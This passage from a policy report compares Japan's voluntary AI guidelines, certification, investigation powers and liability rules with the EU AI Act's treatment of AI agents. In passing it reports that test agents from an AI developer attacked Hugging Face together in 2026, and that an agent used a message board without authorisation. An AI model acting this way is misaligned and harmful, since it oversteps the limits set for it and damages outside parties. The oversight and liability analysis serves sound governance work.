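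In the private sector, pressure to follow the rules comes from customers. In interviews that MIC summarised in February 2025, a vendor said that several customers had asked it to comply with the AI Guidelines for Business. The vendor was uneasy about this because the ministries wrote the guidelines for companies to adapt, not to follow to the letter. A contract that only requires compliance with the guidelines may therefore lead to disputes. Naming a specific safeguard, such as an approval step before the agent pays a new account, would be more useful.

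A vendor cannot always pass these requirements on. One provider told MIC in 2024 that it could not fulfil its responsibilities alone, and that getting developers and customers to do their share took considerable effort. It suspected that many other companies attached little importance to guidelines without legal force.

The risk of a negligence claim may also lead companies to follow the guidelines, even if no judge ever mentions them. But a lawsuit requires someone who has suffered harm, knows that an AI system caused it and is willing to sue.

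### Certification

Customers who cannot judge an AI service themselves may be able to rely on someone who has examined it. On 30 June 2026, the Japan Cloud Industry Association (ASPIC) announced a certificate for cloud services that use generative AI. Under ASPIC's rules, the scheme is meant to help local governments and small companies compare services. To qualify, a provider must properly disclose information on safety and reliability and meet a certain standard of service. The disclosures cover details that customers would struggle to find out alone, such as which model the service uses and whether the provider trains AI on customers' data.

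Openness could work quite well commercially, because providers gain something from it if buyers favour certified services. ASPIC, which has certified cloud services since 2008, cites a 2023 IPA survey in which about 44 percent of users of online software either required its certification or took it into account when choosing a service (ASPIC, 2026).

Certification is still modest in scale. ASPIC's schemes have certified 336 services from 225 companies in 18 years, and the generative AI scheme only started taking applications in July 2026. ASPIC counts more than 1,000 generative AI cloud services that companies offer or plan to offer in Japan and abroad. ASPIC is a trade association with over 1,400 members, so it certifies the industry it represents, though it describes itself as a neutral third party.

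The certificate also lags behind the guidelines, which are themselves revised slowly. ASPIC used version 1.1 of the AI Guidelines for Business when it wrote its disclosure standard, although version 1.2, which includes material on agents, had come out three months earlier. Each time MIC and METI revise the guidelines, ASPIC has to revise its standard and providers have to update their disclosures before customers benefit.

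### Reputation and the training-data principles

Companies with well-known brands have another reason to follow voluntary rules. LY Corporation, which runs the Line messaging app and Yahoo Japan, set up a department for AI ethics and governance in October 2023. The department wrote internal rules, opened an advice desk for employees and made training compulsory for all staff. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, LY consults the guidelines when it turns abstract principles into company rules, and told MIC's panel that Japan had nothing else like them.

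LY Corporation has a lot to lose if its AI goes wrong. It says in *Responsible AI Initiatives* that it wants to become Japan's most active user of generative AI, and it depends on consumers trusting it with their messages and searches. It set up its governance department six months before version 1.0 of the guidelines appeared, so the guidelines helped a company that had already decided to act. That help is valuable, but it does not show that the guidelines can lead a reluctant company to act.

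In August 2026 the Japanese government tried to use reputation more deliberately by releasing draft principles on how generative AI companies should handle intellectual property. An expert panel largely approved the principles, which ask companies to publish an outline of the programs they use to collect training data, avoid pirate sites and, under certain conditions, tell rights holders whether their works are in the data. Japan Today's *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement* gives the example of an artist who finds a similar AI-generated work online and begins preparing a lawsuit.

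The principles are not binding and carry no penalties, but a company that does not comply has to explain why. Watanabe of the law firm Miyake (2026) points out that a company with no system for answering questions must say so and say when it will have one. The Cabinet Office plans to publish a list of companies that accept the principles, so customers and business partners can see who has signed up. The AI Guidelines for Business have no comparable list.

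The principles also apply to foreign companies that provide AI systems or services in Japan, according to The Japan Times' *Government urges AI firms to disclose learning data* (2026). This improves on guidance that reaches foreign developers mainly through their Japanese customers. But a list of companies that accept the principles puts pressure only on those that want to be on it. A developer in California with millions of Japanese users may prefer staying off the list to answering questions about its training data. Companies can also decline to disclose trade secrets and security information. That exception is reasonable, but they could stretch it to cover most of what a rights holder wants to know.

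These principles concern copyright, not agents, but the method would transfer easily. MIC and METI could ask providers to state publicly whether their agents need approval before making payments, keep detailed logs and have a stop button. They could also ask providers to explain any gaps. Customers could check most of these answers themselves, which is much harder to do with a general statement that a company values safety.

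### Reports under the Hiroshima Process

Japan has also promoted voluntary disclosure internationally. When it chaired the G7 in 2023, it launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The guidelines include this code. Since February 2025, developers have been able to report how they follow it, under what MIC and METI describe as a voluntary framework. The OECD runs the framework and publishes the answers.

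The OECD's first analysis of the reports, from September 2025, covered 20 organisations. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft took part, as did Japanese companies such as NTT, NEC and Fujitsu. Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers did not. The scheme had therefore attracted several of the most important developers without legal pressure, but the companies that most need scrutiny on safety are unlikely to be the most willing to take part.

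All participants answer the same questionnaire, which makes their answers easier to compare. At its launch it had seven sections, on subjects such as evaluating risks, information security and labelling AI-generated content. None dealt specifically with agents. A company could complete the questionnaire without saying what its agents can access, which actions need approval or how quickly someone can stop them.

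The OECD does not audit companies' answers about how they apply the Hiroshima code. OpenAI had taken part in this reporting more than a year before its agents broke into Hugging Face, so a company's public account of its risk management does not guarantee that those measures will work during a test. The Hiroshima code is also not backed by a statute, unlike the EU's code of practice, which companies can use to show that they meet legal duties.

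Most ordinary Japanese companies could not have pressed developers to report, because they had not heard of the Hiroshima process. In MIC's 2024 survey, 29 of 80 respondents knew its principles for organisations that develop advanced AI, and 42 knew none of the international guidelines on AI.

### Compliance with voluntary commitments elsewhere

Japan's surveys depend on what companies say about themselves. Researchers in the United States have instead compared companies' promises with their public record. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies on these commitments with a detailed rubric, using only what the companies had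 disclosed.

The average score was 52 percent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. These scores do not necessarily mean that the companies broke their promises, because a company that guards its weights carefully but says nothing about it would also score zero. But customers and governments cannot tell such a company from a careless one, and reputation can enforce a promise only if outsiders can see whether the company keeps it.

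Companies did somewhat better on a promise that was easier to check. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, developers began signing a commitment to publish frameworks for managing severe risks by the next summit, in February 2025. Twenty companies eventually signed, and METR counted twelve with published frameworks in 2025. Anyone could see whether a framework existed, yet eight signatories had not published one. Publishing a framework also doesn't guarantee that a company will follow it when a profitable model is nearly ready.

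*A Global Perspective of Soft Law Programs for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Gutierrez and Marchant, 2021) covers 634 soft-law programmes on AI from 2001 to 2019. Only about three in ten publicly mentioned a way of enforcing or implementing their provisions. Japan's procurement check sheets and planned list of companies are therefore more of a check than many voluntary programmes had.

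### Companies that do not take part

Voluntary uptake in Japan is arguably working. Companies are writing the guidelines into their own rules, some customers ask for them, and an industry association has based a certificate partly on them, all without fines. A company that adapts the guidelines to its own risks may also do better than one that fills in forms to satisfy an inspector. Even if the survey figures are too high for Japanese business as a whole, they cover many of the technology companies that supply other businesses.

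Average uptake of voluntary rules is a poor measure of safety when agents can harm outsiders. If nine out of ten manufacturers stop their purchasing agents from editing bank details, a fraudster can still target the tenth, and the other nine companies' precautions don't protect its suppliers.

Some companies don't use the guidelines because they find them too difficult. One respondent told MIC that it had tried to read them and given up, and others doubted that a small company or start-up could work out what to do. The October 2026 draft may make this worse, because it would have business users check agents' logs, review their permissions and set procedures for stopping them. Nihon Jiji Shimbun thinks these measures suit the IT department of a large company better than a small business or a town hall. The secretariat has asked panel members whether any of the measures are too difficult.

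The ministries can do a lot for these companies without changing the law. They could list a few minimum safeguards for small users and ask providers to switch them on by default. A shop with eight employees shouldn't have to design an approval procedure if the software company could supply one.

Other companies understand the guidelines but do not want to pay to follow them. In the 2024 survey, one provider worried that compliance could put it at a disadvantage against competitors that did not comply. Another respondent said that following the guidelines in trial projects raised costs so much that neither it nor its customers benefited. If two vendors offer similar agents and only one pays for careful testing and logging, a buyer who cannot see the difference will probably choose the cheaper one.

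Certification and public lists can reduce this disadvantage when buyers know to look for them. They help much less when the buyer also saves money and someone else bears the risk. Shorter guidelines would not change these incentives. Some firms have refused to cooperate even with a state investigation.

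## What Japan can do after harm: investigation, guidance and liability

According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, the Cabinet Office's working group on AI law mentioned these refusals in an outline of 18 November 2026 but did not name the companies or the inquiries. This makes it hard to tell how serious the refusals were. Ignoring a general questionnaire does less damage than withholding the logs of an agent that has just emptied a customer's account, but the AI Promotion Act gives the government equally little power to act in either case.

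Victims can also sue, which may put more pressure on companies than anything the Cabinet Office does. But Japanese courts have decided few cases about harm caused by AI, and people harmed by an agent may not know whom to sue.

### The powers in the AI Promotion Act

The Act's main tool is Article 16, which directs the state to gather information on how people develop and use AI, and to analyse cases in which someone has infringed people's rights or interests by using AI for a wrongful purpose or in an improper way. The state then uses the results to give companies guidance, advice and information, and to take "other necessary measures". Article 7 calls for companies that use AI in their business to cooperate, but neither article carries a penalty.

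Suppose the purchasing agent from the earlier example has sent forty manufacturers' payments to fraudsters. Officials could ask the software company for its logs, work out what went wrong, advise the company to stop the agent from editing bank details, and warn other customers. But the company could withhold the logs and leave the feature on, and this Act gives officials no power to fine it or order it to stop the agent.

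The working group discussed these limits at its first meeting, on 28 October. The minutes, which Nihon Jiji Shimbun summarised, don't identify the speakers. One comment was that voluntary information gathering works only in some cases, and that it may be time to require certain disclosures by law. Another was that Article 16 assumes someone's rights have already been infringed, so it is unclear whether the state can ask for a report when there is only a risk of harm.

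This is a serious gap for agents, because the most useful warning may come before anyone is hurt. When an OpenAI employee noticed an agent using a message board in May 2026, there was no victim and so no infringement to analyse. Japanese officials could have asked OpenAI general questions about trends in AI, but they would first have needed a reason to ask.

### Laws that already bind companies

Other Japanese laws do have penalties. Legal 500's *Japan Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the Civil Code, the Product Liability Act and the Penal Code as laws that apply to defective AI systems. Others cover personal data, copyright, consumer protection and particular industries. If an agent emails a customer list to a stranger, the Personal Information Protection Commission can order the company to correct how it handles data, and ignoring that order is a crime. A bank is responsible to its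 regulator for an agent's mistakes, just as it is for a clerk's.

Members of the working group wanted to keep using these laws and warned against treating every risk as a matter for AI law. Habuka's argument for updating existing rules is much the same, and it is right for many agents. A travel agency shouldn't need separate refund rules just because software made the booking.

But the existing laws fit some problems poorly. One member pointed out that industry laws mostly govern how companies use AI and don't cover the development and testing of models. The Hugging Face attack happened during testing. Criminal law normally requires intent, and no person intended that attack. Consumer law mostly assumes that a person reads an offer and decides whether to accept it. Japan's Consumer Commission, which advises the government, has set up an expert panel on AI. At its second meeting, in March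 2026, the panel heard presentations on how AI is changing the way consumers make decisions.

### Grok and Sora 2

Japan's two best-known attempts to correct an AI company's conduct involve image and video generators. It is unclear how far the Cabinet Office relied on Article 16 in either case, but both show what a request without a penalty can achieve.

In January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to create sexualised images of real women and children on the social network X. Japan's Cabinet Office asked X to improve immediately. On 16 January, Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, said that X had not replied and that the government would consider all options, including legal measures, if nothing improved, according to Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026). She also indicated that other platforms might face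 similar action, as Invezz's *X faces fresh Japan scrutiny as Grok deepfake concerns spread worldwide* (2026) reported.

By then xAI had changed Grok. On 14 January it announced that it had blocked all users on X from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). It had placed some limits on image generation the week before. California's attorney general also opened an investigation on 14 January, and two days later sent xAI a cease and desist letter citing criminal and civil law.

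Japan's request was probably not the main reason for the change, since X had not answered it and xAI was facing criticism in several countries. The request may have added a little to that pressure, and people in Japan benefited from the new restrictions either way. But if Japan relies on others to apply pressure, it can't count on them to care about the next problem, particularly one that mostly affects people in Japan.

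OpenAI released its video generator, Sora 2, on 30 September 2025, and people soon used it to make videos closely resembling Japanese anime. The Cabinet Office responded quickly, asking OpenAI on 6 October to prevent copyright infringement, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Urges OpenAI to Address Copyright Issues* (2025). Officials also warned that they might use the AI Promotion Act to investigate, according to the news aggregator Particle.news.

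It is less clear what OpenAI changed in response. On the day of the request, Dataconomy's *OpenAI Sora 2 requires opt-in for Nintendo, Pokémon content* (2025) reported that rights holders would have to give permission before users could generate their characters. If so, OpenAI had probably decided on this before it could respond to the Cabinet Office. But according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, the minister for intellectual property strategy described a plan four days later that would require rights holders to opt out, with stronger filters and more openness about training data. Under an opt-out system, artists have to find out about the problem themselves and object.

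On 27 October 2025 CODA, an anti-piracy association for Japan's content industry, asked OpenAI to stop training on its members' works without permission and to deal properly with their complaints. CODA argued in its announcement (2025) that Japanese copyright law generally requires permission in advance, and that a company cannot escape liability by letting rights holders object later. The two kept talking, and on 27 March 2026 OpenAI told CODA that it was ending Sora 2. In its statement on the closure (2026), CODA called this a milestone in its efforts but did not claim to have caused it, and noted that other companies were launching similar services.

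Both cases are poor guides to agents, because harm from agents can be harder to notice. The images and videos were public, so officials, journalists and rights holders noticed the problem within days. An agent's mistaken payment is recorded in one company's accounts, and the company may prefer not to disclose it. The Cabinet Office might not learn of the mistake for months, so it could not send a request within six days.

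### METI's guidance on civil liability

When a government request fails, the victim can still claim compensation. METI's guidance of April 2026 uses seven invented cases involving AI to show who might have to pay. METI published it partly to encourage companies to use AI, since some hesitate when they don't know who would pay for an accident. METI stresses that the guidance creates no new rules and that judges may disagree with it.

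METI classifies AI by whether a person is supposed to make the final decision. If the AI only assists, the person must be as careful as they would be without it. In one case, a delivery driver running late follows an AI's route down a bad road, runs a wheel off the edge and damages a parcel. The driver should have judged whether the road was safe, so they are probably negligent and the delivery company is liable for its employee. The company that made the AI is unlikely to owe anything if it explained that drivers must check the road themselves.

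The other category is AI that people rely on to replace their own judgment. According to METI's summary of the guidance, such AI must offer a benefit that would be hard to achieve if a person had to step in, and be at least as accurate and safe as an ordinary person doing the same work. The business using it has to set up and run the whole process properly, but does not have to check every result. The developer or provider has to design the AI to be reasonably safe and tell the business how to control the risks.

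In METI's example, an AI inspection system finds about 98 percent of foreign objects under certain conditions but misses the tip of a knife blade in a bag, and the tip injures a customer. The inspection company is probably not negligent if it used skilled reviewers where they were needed and checked that the AI was not getting worse. The AI's developer is also unlikely to be liable if the system was as accurate as a person and met the terms of the contract.

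This is a sensible standard, since nobody expects human inspectors to find everything. But it means someone can be hurt even when every company involved with the AI took proper care. The customer in this case could probably still claim from the maker of the bag, because a bag with a blade in it is a defective product. A person harmed by an agent that only sends emails and makes payments may have no such manufacturer to claim from.

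The guidance devotes about four pages to agents and about twenty to warehouse robots. In METI's example, a company that sells online courses uses a customer service agent that looks up information on its own. The agent wrongly tells a customer that a course qualifies for a public subsidy, and the customer signs up. METI says the agent could belong in either category, depending on how accurate it is and how the company uses it. METI's study group decided against special liability rules for agents, according to the EU-Japan Centre's *Japanese policy and regulatory developments March 2026* (2026).

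The categories stop a company from avoiding blame by saying that the AI decided. They also show that the course seller should have chosen a sufficiently accurate system, designed the process around it and made clear to customers that an AI was answering. PwC's legal arm points out in *AI Governance Required of AI Agent Users* (2026) that traditional negligence law was built around human judgment and does not easily cover the risks of AI that people rely on in this way.

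However, one agent can fall into both categories. A manufacturer might approve every order above ¥1 million and let the agent handle smaller ones alone. For the smaller orders, the manufacturer would want to show that the agent is at least as reliable as an ordinary buyer, but it may find no published safety results that support this. If the agent turned out to be less reliable, the manufacturer should have been checking those orders from the start.

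METI acknowledges that it cannot yet set out in detail who is liable when an agent causes harm. Its study group also did not discuss cases involving open-source AI, or cases in which the developer, provider and business user are three separate companies, which is one of the most common arrangements for business agents.

### An unwanted purchase and an uncancelled hotel room

On 24 November 2026, another government panel began discussing liability for AI and compensation for victims. Jiji Press's *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability* (2026) gives two examples of harm where legal responsibility is unclear: an agent buys something its user did not want, or fails to cancel a hotel reservation. The table roughly outlines how existing law might apply to each.

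| Type of claim | User | Provider | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | May have to pay the shop or hotel | Owes the user what its terms of service promise | Often has no contract with the user |
| Negligence | May owe outsiders compensation for careless use | May be liable for careless design or missing warnings | May be liable for the same failings in the model |
| Product liability | Normally none | None for software alone | None for software alone |

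Suppose a shopper asks an agent for one box of printer paper and it orders forty. The shop did nothing wrong and will expect payment. Software cannot be a party to a contract, so the shop could argue that the shopper placed the order using the agent as a tool. The shopper could reply that they never agreed to buy forty boxes. Kitahama noted in April that there had been little discussion of who is liable for such contracts.

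The Civil Code lets people cancel a contract made because of an important mistake, though usually not if they were grossly careless. A special law protects consumers who make careless mistakes in online orders, unless the shop asked them to confirm the order first, as most online shops do. But here the agent would click the button, and it is unclear whether a court would count that as the shopper's confirmation. Calling this the shopper's mistake is also odd, because the shopper asked for the right thing.

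The hotel case is simpler for the hotel. It never received a cancellation, so it can charge its normal no-show fee. The traveller then has to recover the money from the agent's provider, whose terms probably limit what it will pay. The Consumer Contract Act invalidates terms that completely exclude a business's liability, which helps a tourist but not a company that uses the same agent to book business trips. Few customers of either kind would hire a lawyer to recover ¥30,000.

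METI's guidance on negligence mainly covers claims by third parties. For example, the agent might book all twelve rooms at a small inn for one traveller, causing the inn to turn other guests away. If the traveller cannot pay, the inn might sue the provider, with which it has no contract. It would have to show that the provider could have foreseen this kind of error and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Limiting the number of rooms per booking seems like a reasonable step, so the inn might win. Its case against the developer of the underlying model would be weaker, because the developer may not have known that anyone would use the model to book hotels.

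Under product liability, the inn would not have to prove carelessness, but the Product Liability Act covers only physical products. In METI's case of a warehouse robot that hits a worker, a court would probably find a design defect if a software bug had disabled the robot's safety stop. The Act would not cover a similar bug in an agent that only works online.

Updates complicate liability even for the robot. Courts normally ask whether a product was defective when the maker delivered it, but a bug may arrive in an update a year later. METI describes two views. Under one, the maker is liable only if the cause was present at delivery, while under the other, a court can consider later updates if the product was meant to receive them. Developers change agents so often that Japan would have to settle this question if it extended the Act to software.

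It may do so. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) reports that the Act is under review, and the Consumer Affairs Agency has studied the new EU rules, which cover software.

The new liability panel has 12 members and hopes to report as early as June 2027. Its chair, Joji Shishido of the University of Tokyo, also leads the Cabinet Office's working group on AI law, which should help keep the two groups' work consistent. Akihisa Shiozaki, the state minister for digital transformation, told the panel's first meeting that the aim was to avoid a "vacuum of responsibility". A report in June 2027 would come 29 months after OpenAI released Operator, and any change to the law would take longer.

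### What victims can prove

A victim who knows whom to sue still needs evidence, and the companies hold most of it. The traveller can show that the booking was not cancelled but cannot show why. The cause could be a fault in the model, a change to the hotel's website or an unclear instruction.

Under the Code of Civil Procedure, a court can order a company to hand over documents. If the company objects that they contain trade secrets, the court weighs the harm of disclosure against the need for the evidence. An order helps only if the company kept the relevant records, such as logs.

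Courts sometimes ease the burden of proof by presuming that a company was negligent. METI thinks this might be possible for AI in exceptional cases, for example when the harm is serious, the company holds most of the evidence and it has already broken another duty. Courts can also presume a defect when a product behaves abnormally in normal use. But it is hard to tell whether an autonomous machine is behaving abnormally or as its designers intended. An agent that orders forty boxes of paper may be broken, or it may have found a bulk discount while following an instruction to save money.

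According to METI, Japanese courts may be able to hear a negligence claim against a foreign company if the company offers its service in Japanese or if the wrongful act took place in Japan. If the harm occurred in Japan, the courts would normally apply Japanese law. But if the company has no assets in Japan, the victim would probably need a foreign court's help to collect any damages.

In its August 2025 briefing, METI worried that the technical expertise needed in AI cases could prolong trials and delay compensation. Waiting for a judgment is harder for a traveller or a small inn than for a company.

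### Whether later accountability deters harm

Supporters of correcting harm after it happens argue that companies take care in advance because they know they may have to pay later. If that is true, the government does not need to choose safeguards for them. The provider of a booking agent probably knows better than any ministry whether an approval step or a spending limit would prevent more mistakes, and it can change its safeguards without waiting for new guidelines.

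But a company has enough reason to take care only if it expects to pay for much of the harm it causes. Suppose a provider could prevent 1,000 mistaken orders a year, each costing a customer ¥50,000, by adding an approval step that costs the provider ¥20 million a year. The step is worth adding because it would save customers ¥50 million. But if only one customer in ten gets compensation, the provider saves just ¥5 million in payouts and loses ¥15 million overall. It would break even only if four customers in ten were compensated.

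Some countries make up for this by awarding victims more than they lost. Japanese courts do not award such punitive damages. The large fines that METI's study group proposed in 2021 would have served a similar purpose, but the AI Promotion Act does not include them.

Reputation makes up for some of the difference, because a provider whose agent keeps ordering too much paper will lose customers even if nobody sues. This works best when customers suffer the harm themselves and can tell which product caused it. It works less well in cases like that of the inn, which lost its guests but was never the provider's customer.

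Uncertainty about who is responsible weakens deterrence further. If a developer, a provider and a business user each expect one of the others to pay, each has less reason to spend money on safety. Japanese law partly addresses this because it can hold several wrongdoers jointly liable for the whole loss, in some cases even if nobody can tell which of them caused it. The victim could then collect from whichever company has money. But the victim must first show that the companies behaved wrongfully, and each may have taken reasonable care with its own part.

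Unclear liability can also deter careful organisations more than careless ones. A cautious hospital may decide not to use an agent, which is the effect METI worries about, while a less careful business may assume that nobody will sue it successfully. Clearer rules would help the hospital to use agents and give the business a reason to take more care.

The threat of liability may prevent some harm that cannot be undone, such as a clinic's agent leaking a patient's medical history. A large award against one clinic might persuade others to restrict their agents. But the threat stops working when the possible loss exceeds what a company can pay. A start-up with ¥100 million goes bankrupt whether its agent causes losses of ¥100 million or ¥10 billion, so it has little financial reason to prevent the larger loss.

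The compulsory insurance that METI's study group suggested could help with this. An insurer would charge more for an agent that can send payments without approval, so the start-up would pay part of the cost before any accident. But the insurer would first need data on how often such agents fail.

Negligence law also excuses harm that a company could not have foreseen, which makes it weakest against new kinds of failure. Before July 2026, a developer could perhaps have argued that nobody expected hundreds of its test agents to attack another company together, but that argument would be much harder to make now. In this respect, liability improves with experience, as agile governance is meant to, although the lesson came only after Hugging Face was attacked.

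There is little evidence on how well investigation, guidance or liability works for AI agents in Japan. The threat of liability is probably strongest against a retailer whose agent quotes the wrong price, because the customer knows whom to blame and the loss is small enough to repay. It is much weaker if the victim is a third party, three companies share control of the agent and nobody kept a full record.

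Better records would help victims and investigators, but companies have to start keeping them before anything goes wrong. Insurance and a system for reporting incidents also need to be in place beforehand. Correcting harm afterwards therefore depends on some duties that apply in advance. Japan has so far left most of these duties voluntary, although the government now plans to add penalties to its AI law.

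## How the EU AI Act applies to agents, and how quickly it changes

The EU AI Act makes some of these advance duties compulsory, such as keeping logs and reporting serious incidents. But its strictest duties on AI products apply only to a list of sensitive uses, which excludes many business agents. The EU has also postponed those duties until December 2027 at the earliest. The Act does more to regulate the developers of the most capable models. Their duties already apply, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine them since August 2026.

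### How the Act covers agents

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, almost four years before OpenAI released Operator, and the final text has no definition of an agent. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model are enough to cover agents. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, consider the omission deliberate. Lawmakers defined AI systems by what they do, including operating with "varying levels of autonomy", so that the definition would not need updating for every new design.

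The Act bans a few practices whatever the agent is for, including harmful manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities and some kinds of social scoring. If a sales agent learned to pressure confused elderly customers into ruinous contracts, its provider could break the law without intending to. The Commission says providers may need to build in safeguards against this.

Providers must also make clear when people are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and the Commission's guidance names agents as an example, according to AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*. Staufer and colleagues had found that most agents had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI, so the rule addresses a gap. It may not help a hotel when an agent fills in its online form, because the agent is arguably not interacting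 with a person.

The strictest rules are for high-risk systems, which are those that a provider intends for one of eight listed areas, such as recruitment, education or the courts, and those that act as safety components in certain regulated products. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, document it, keep it accurate and secure, and design it for logging and human oversight. Nannini and colleagues sort business agents into nine categories, four of which show how much depends on an agent's purpose.

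| Agent | Typical actions | Is it high-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Screens CVs and ranks candidates | Yes |
| Customer service | Answers questions and issues refunds | Only if it feeds into credit or insurance decisions |
| Finance and accounting | Checks invoices and triggers payments | Only if it assesses creditworthiness |
| Coding | Writes, tests and deploys software | Not normally |

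The purchasing agent belongs with the accounting agents, so it is probably not high-risk, even though it can send a manufacturer's money to a fraudster. A recruitment agent will have to meet the full list of requirements even if it only ranks CVs. EU lawmakers sorted AI mainly by the area in which companies use it and the rights at stake, not by what it can access. This is reasonable because a rejected applicant may never learn that AI was involved, while a manufacturer that loses money has a strong incentive to fix the problem. But the manufacturer's supplier, which also loses out, gets little more protection from the Act than it would in Japan. Other EU laws, such as those on data protection and the cybersecurity of products, may still apply.

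General-purpose agents are harder to classify, because the same assistant can book a train and shortlist job applicants. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes draft guidelines from May 2026 under which such an agent counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly rules out high-risk uses in all its materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the rest of the material suggests that such uses are feasible. According to *Boiling the Frog* (2026), the draft also treats several AI systems that carry out linked actions as one high-risk system. That paper concludes that if an employee uses a general-purpose agent to filter applications, the agent's provider must meet the high-risk requirements.

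A provider will probably prefer to state clearly that its agent is not for recruitment. A company that uses the agent for recruitment anyway could then become the legal provider of a high-risk system, and the original provider would not have to help it comply. A small firm could take on a provider's duties just by asking its AI office assistant to shortlist job applicants.

### Duties on the underlying model

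The developer of the model inside an agent has separate duties. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, every general-purpose model needs technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of its training content. If the model carries systemic risk, its developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

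The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. A common rule of thumb estimates this from the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) and the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. In that case, the developer can argue that the model does not pose that level of risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and may consider its autonomy and use of tools.

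Developers can follow a code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet these duties. Under the code, they must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They also have to test how a model behaves when it uses tools, as it would inside an agent. Two of the four risks, loss of control and cyberattacks, describe the Hugging Face attack far better than anything in the Japanese ministries' list of 21 risks. The code appeared six months after Operator and eight months before Japan's guidelines defined an agent.

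However, an agent can fall outside most of these rules if it runs on a smaller model and has no high-risk purpose. Gardhouse and colleagues attribute this to the Act's focus on models and products, since an agent's risks depend heavily on its tools, permissions and surroundings. A company can make an agent much more dangerous in an afternoon by giving it access to the payroll system, without retraining the model or changing the agent's stated purpose.

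### Oversight, logs and incident reports

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Staff must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when something goes wrong, override its output and stop it safely. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this is always possible for agents. An agent may complete a hundred steps before anyone has read the first, and a payment can't be undone once it has left the bank.

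They also found a gap between the duties of the provider and those of the business using the agent. The provider must build in oversight or tell the business how to arrange it. The business must assign competent staff and monitor the system, but the Act does not clearly require it to carry out all of the provider's oversight measures.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) gives a more optimistic assessment. It argues that Article 14 envisages an arrangement in which a person approves or rejects an action and the system logs the decision. It adds that this works only if the software requests approval at the right times. But people can still approve requests without reading them, whether oversight is a legal duty, as in the EU, or a guideline, as in Japan.

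The Act's logging requirement suits agents better. High-risk systems must automatically record their operation, as far as is technically feasible. But the records may stop where an outside tool takes over. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that many toolmakers are neither model providers nor system providers under the Act, so the Act relies mainly on contracts for information from them.

Agents that change with use cause a further problem because a provider assesses a high-risk system before selling it, and a change the provider did not plan for may require a new assessment. An agent that remembers past tasks can change without anyone deciding to change it. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace how its behaviour has drifted. That would keep some agents out of recruitment or education, which is arguably right.

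Providers of high-risk systems will also have to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. This duty applies only if the system caused the harm or is reasonably likely to have caused it, which is harder to establish when several companies control parts of the same agent. The provider must investigate, but Gardhouse and colleagues found no specific requirement to report the results. Without those results, officials may not learn how to prevent further failures.

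An early warning, such as the message board at OpenAI, may not count as a serious incident either. But the Commission, unlike Japanese officials, can demand information from a model developer before anyone is harmed.

### The timetable and the postponement

The EU has introduced the Act in stages and has already changed the schedule once, through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The dates below come mainly from Gardhouse and colleagues, the Council of the EU's *Timeline* and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

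| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models begin to apply |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Omnibus |
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties begin, and the Commission gains enforcement powers over model developers |
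| 2 December 2027 | Duties on stand-alone high-risk systems begin, 16 months later than planned |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties on high-risk systems inside products begin, a year later than planned |

The EU took more than five years to get from its 2021 proposal to enforceable rules on models. Lawmakers did not consider general-purpose AI until late in the negotiations, so a large part of the law is newer than the proposal.

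The recitals of the Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), officially attribute the delay to the late arrival of both the technical standards that companies needed and the national bodies responsible for supervision and assessment, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Competitiveness was also a motive. Marilena Raouna, a Cypriot minister, called the law a step towards a more competitive EU in *Artificial Intelligence*, published by EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service.

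The EU did not postpone the AI Act's existing prohibitions or its duties on general-purpose models, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. The Omnibus also added a prohibition on AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent, which applies from December 2026. Japan had raised the same problem with X in January and received no reply for at least several days. The EU took most of the year to produce a general rule, but companies must follow it, whereas X could ignore Japan's request.

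The EU passed the Omnibus in just over seven months, less than the time between the last two versions of Japan's guidelines. So legislators can amend a statute quickly when they agree on the aim. They passed the Omnibus largely to gain time, and it came into force only six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied.

### Flexible text with a legal duty behind it

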